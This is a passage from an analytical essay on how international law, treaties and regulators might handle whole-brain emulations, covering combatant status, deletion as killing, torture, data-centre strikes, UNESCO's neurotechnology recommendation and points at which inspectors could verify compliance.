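Bostrom also gives arguments against a singleton, a single authority over the whole world. If one state turns bad, others can overtake it, take in its refugees, intervene, or show its people a better example, but there would be no other states to do this under a bad singleton. He thinks a bad singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control stopped all internal opposition. Emulation would make that easier, because a ruler could keep resetting a police force of identical emulations. Trying to create a singleton by force could also start the war it was meant to prevent.

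Bostrom considers it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands into nations and international organisations. The trend is less clear than that suggests, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. Hanson's reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias adds that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. That objection applies less to a treaty, because inspectors from rival states can agree on a count of freezers without sharing values.

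A rough calculation shows why people disagree about the risk. If the chance of catastrophic war is 0.5% each year, it adds up to about 39% over a century. A singleton that removed that risk but had a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would make disaster less likely, but survivors of a war might rebuild, whereas the tyranny would never end. Nobody has good estimates for either probability, so it is safer to start with narrow treaties that name particular weapons, expire unless renewed and let members leave, even though a state that wants to cheat could use the right to leave.

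### Soldier, civilian or equipment?

Until such treaties exist, emulations would come under laws written for people and things. None of the main treaties on the conduct of war mentions emulations. The table shows how much would depend on how lawyers classified an emulated officer.

| Category | When an enemy may attack | What a captor may do |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant | At any time, unless the officer has surrendered or cannot fight | Hold the officer as a prisoner of war, without coercion or experiments, until the fighting ends |
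| Civilian | Only while the officer takes a direct part in the fighting | Detain the officer humanely and perhaps prosecute |
| Equipment | Whenever destroying it gives a definite military advantage | Keep, study, copy or erase it |

Grimal and Pollard (2020), in *"Embodied AI" and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*, ask whether only humans can be civilians, or whether robots could be too. They explain that, under current interpretations, a weapon is not a combatant, and the human who orders its use is the one taking part in the fighting. But they conclude that if people ever become unable to tell robots from humans on the battlefield, the law should treat both as civilians. An emulation has a better claim to civilian status than a robot, because it remembers being a person whom the law protected. But this test might not help an emulation, because a soldier could easily tell racks of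 computers from a human.

Governments would be tempted to classify their own emulated generals as combatants and the enemy's as software. HLS PILAC's *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025), from a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict, contends that arguably only natural persons, meaning humans, can carry out a state's duties under the law of war, which would make this double standard harder to defend. A commander who approves a target has to weigh the likely harm to civilians. If a state classed its emulated commander as equipment, it would be admitting that no person had weighed that harm.

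Koecke argues in *Merging man and machine* that soldiers who fire weapons through a brain–computer interface become a means of warfare, so their state must review the arrangement as it would a new weapon. The same reasoning would probably apply to an emulated pilot. Lloyd and Lambert (2026) list combatant status, command responsibility and criminal liability in *Neurotechnology & the law* among the questions that military neurotechnology raises for living soldiers.

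Prisoner-of-war status would give a captured emulation several protections. Grimal and Pollard note that it bars scientific experiments on prisoners and requires their return after the war. They suggest that it might also bar reverse engineering a captured machine, and they leave open whether reprogramming one to change sides would be a war crime. But the rules assume that a prisoner is in one place, and a captor could send an emulated officer home and keep a copy. A new rule could require the captor to return or delete every copy, but a copy that had spent three years in captivity might regard deletion as execution.

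### Is deletion killing?

*The Right to be Uploaded* (Muzyka, 2013) identifies the status of the uploaded entity as the main legal issue. Homicide laws protect human beings, so erasing an emulation would probably count as damage to property or a computer crime unless a court decided that the emulation was a human being. Its status matters mainly for prisoners, civilians and a state's own copies, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy combatants in battle.

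Legislatures could make emulations legal persons, but that might not give them all the protections humans have. A company is a legal person that can own property and sue, but dissolving one is not legally murder. Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have already passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, and a court there would have to decide whether an emulation was AI.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. On this principle, erasing the only copy of a person would be killing. The answer is less clear when other copies survive, because the loss depends on how long the deleted copy has lived apart from them. It could be a year of someone's life, or almost nothing if the copy was made a minute ago. A law could require fresh consent to delete a copy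 after a set time, but any time limit would be arbitrary. Bostrom and Shulman accept that equal moral status need not mean identical legal rights. For example, a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive to make them.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that some of these proposals are too conservative and anthropomorphic, as if they adapted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings it does not fit. The objection is fair when applied to copying, because a right to life for every copy would let one person create a thousand new claims on the state's computers in an afternoon. It is less persuasive for a single emulation that remembers a human life and wants to continue it.

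### Does the ban on torture apply?

The United Nations Convention against Torture covers severe pain or suffering, "whether physical or mental", intentionally inflicted on "a person". Andrew (2025), in *Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture*, thinks the definition may need clarifying for psychological harm caused by neurotechnology, though he is writing about people with bodies. The definition would cover an emulation only if the emulation counts as a person. It would not need a body, because mental suffering is enough. Resetting it to erase the memory would be no defence, because the definition does not require the victim to remember.

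Existing law might protect an emulation in one situation even if the emulation were not a person. A captor who forced a living officer to watch interrogators torment the officer's copy could be inflicting severe mental suffering on the officer. This protection would not apply if the officer were dead or did not know that the copy existed.

### Data centres with people inside

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains how the law applies. A data centre is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. If in doubt, attackers should presume it is civilian and may not bomb it to find out. Even when the target is lawful, they may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military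 advantage they expect.

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. A lawyer told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant legal view, the whole building can become a military objective. States disagree about whether an attacker must still count damage to the civilian parts when weighing the harm of a strike. The United States and Israel do not count those parts separately, at least where an attacker can't hit one part without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross does. The same question would arise if an army's planning system shared a building with 50 civilian emulations that had no backups.

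| What the law considers the emulations to be | Harm that counts on the American and Israeli view | Harm that counts on the Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 civilian deaths | 50 civilian deaths and the damage to civilian servers |
| Data, if data is a protected object | None inside the building | Lost data and damaged servers |
| Data, if data is not a protected object | None inside the building | Damaged servers |

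Whether these 50 count as people would therefore matter more to them than the dispute over civilian parts of a target. Backups would complicate the first row, because an attacker could argue that people who can be restored have not died.

These rules might not cover a cyberattack at all. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) found that states disagree about what counts as an attack. By the end of 2025, only 32 states had published views on how the law of war applies to cyber operations. On a restrictive reading, a cyber operation is an attack only if it causes physical harm, and data is generally not a protected object. On an expansive reading, loss of function is enough, and essential civilian data is protected. A virus that erased a whole emulated city but left its computers intact might not count as an attack on the restrictive reading. Recognising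 the residents as people would strengthen the case that it was an attack, but lawyers would still have to decide whether erasing them was physical harm.

States could reduce the danger by keeping military computing away from civilian emulations. The lawyer whom The Intercept interviewed said that mixing the two could raise legal concerns if it made a strike more likely. Renting computers abroad would not solve the problem. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that an army might attack data centres far from the fighting to cut off an enemy's cloud services, which could spread the conflict to new countries.

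### UNESCO's recommendation

The nearest thing to a global agreement on this technology is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance, but it may still influence later laws. Inside Privacy notes that an earlier UNESCO recommendation, on AI, partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

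*The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, a brochure by the UK, Canadian and German National Commissions for UNESCO, says the recommendation promotes peaceful uses and opposes coercing people to use neurotechnology. The recommendation also says states should prevent neurotechnology from being used for social control or unlawful surveillance of people's mental states. In the brochure, neural data includes information about the structure of the nervous system, so a brain scan made for emulation would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether a running emulation would, because the brochure describes neurotechnology as devices and procedures that interact with the human nervous system, which an emulation no longer has.

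Under the rule on consent, states should require either a person's explicit agreement or "a legal basis" for collecting neural data. A government that wanted to scan dead weapons designers without their prior agreement could pass a law to provide that basis.

### What regulators could watch

Treaties and laws would need points at which inspectors could check compliance. Inspectors could already monitor some of the equipment that emulation needs, but not the emulated minds.

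| Point of control | What observers could see today | What would escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and sales | Most production of advanced chips | Smuggled chips and rented computing |
| Large computing sites | Buildings, power lines and cooling | What the computers are running |
| Brain-scanning sites | Orders for thousands of microscopes | A slow project spread over many laboratories |
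| Neurotechnology exports | Shipments of implants and similar devices | Scanning of dead tissue, which needs no implants |
| Stored minds | Almost nothing | A van carrying 120 hard drives |

Chips are the easiest input to control, because only a few plants make the most advanced ones. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022 because of worries about AI, and the same rules would limit an emulated army. But smugglers have got round them, and regulators who license a sale can't easily tell what the buyer will run on the chips years later.

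Satellites and electricity companies can spot large computing sites. No state could hide the power used by 500 emulated officers, but a single emulation would use only about as much as 10,000 American homes and would look like any other data centre of that size. An outside observer could not tell either site from one running AI. Inspectors inside might recognise a brain model by the constant traffic between its chips, but nobody has tested this method, and an operator could try to disguise the traffic. If engineers compressed an emulation to 20 chips, it would use about as much power as five electric kettles, and inspectors would have to search ordinary offices. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to govern any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers. If emulations were that small, this would require nearly universal surveillance.

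Export rules on neurotechnology would do much less. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on whether to control exports of brain–computer interfaces. Such controls might slow the merging of living soldiers, but present scanning methods use microscopes on dead brains rather than these interfaces. Banning sales of electron microscopes would be impractical because laboratories and chip makers everywhere buy them.

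Scanning a human brain would be hard to hide with today's methods. It would need thousands of electron microscopes, and a few companies make most of the world's supply. The raw images would fill about 67 million large hard drives unless technicians deleted them along the way. Governments could ask manufacturers to report unusually large orders and could license any site that scans whole human brains, with checks on consent and on who receives the data. Cheaper methods such as expansion microscopy might not leave these signs, so regulators would have to review which equipment they monitor as the technology changed.

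Licensing of scanning microscopes would have to start before the first successful scan, because the scanned mind would then be a file that a state could copy without buying another microscope.
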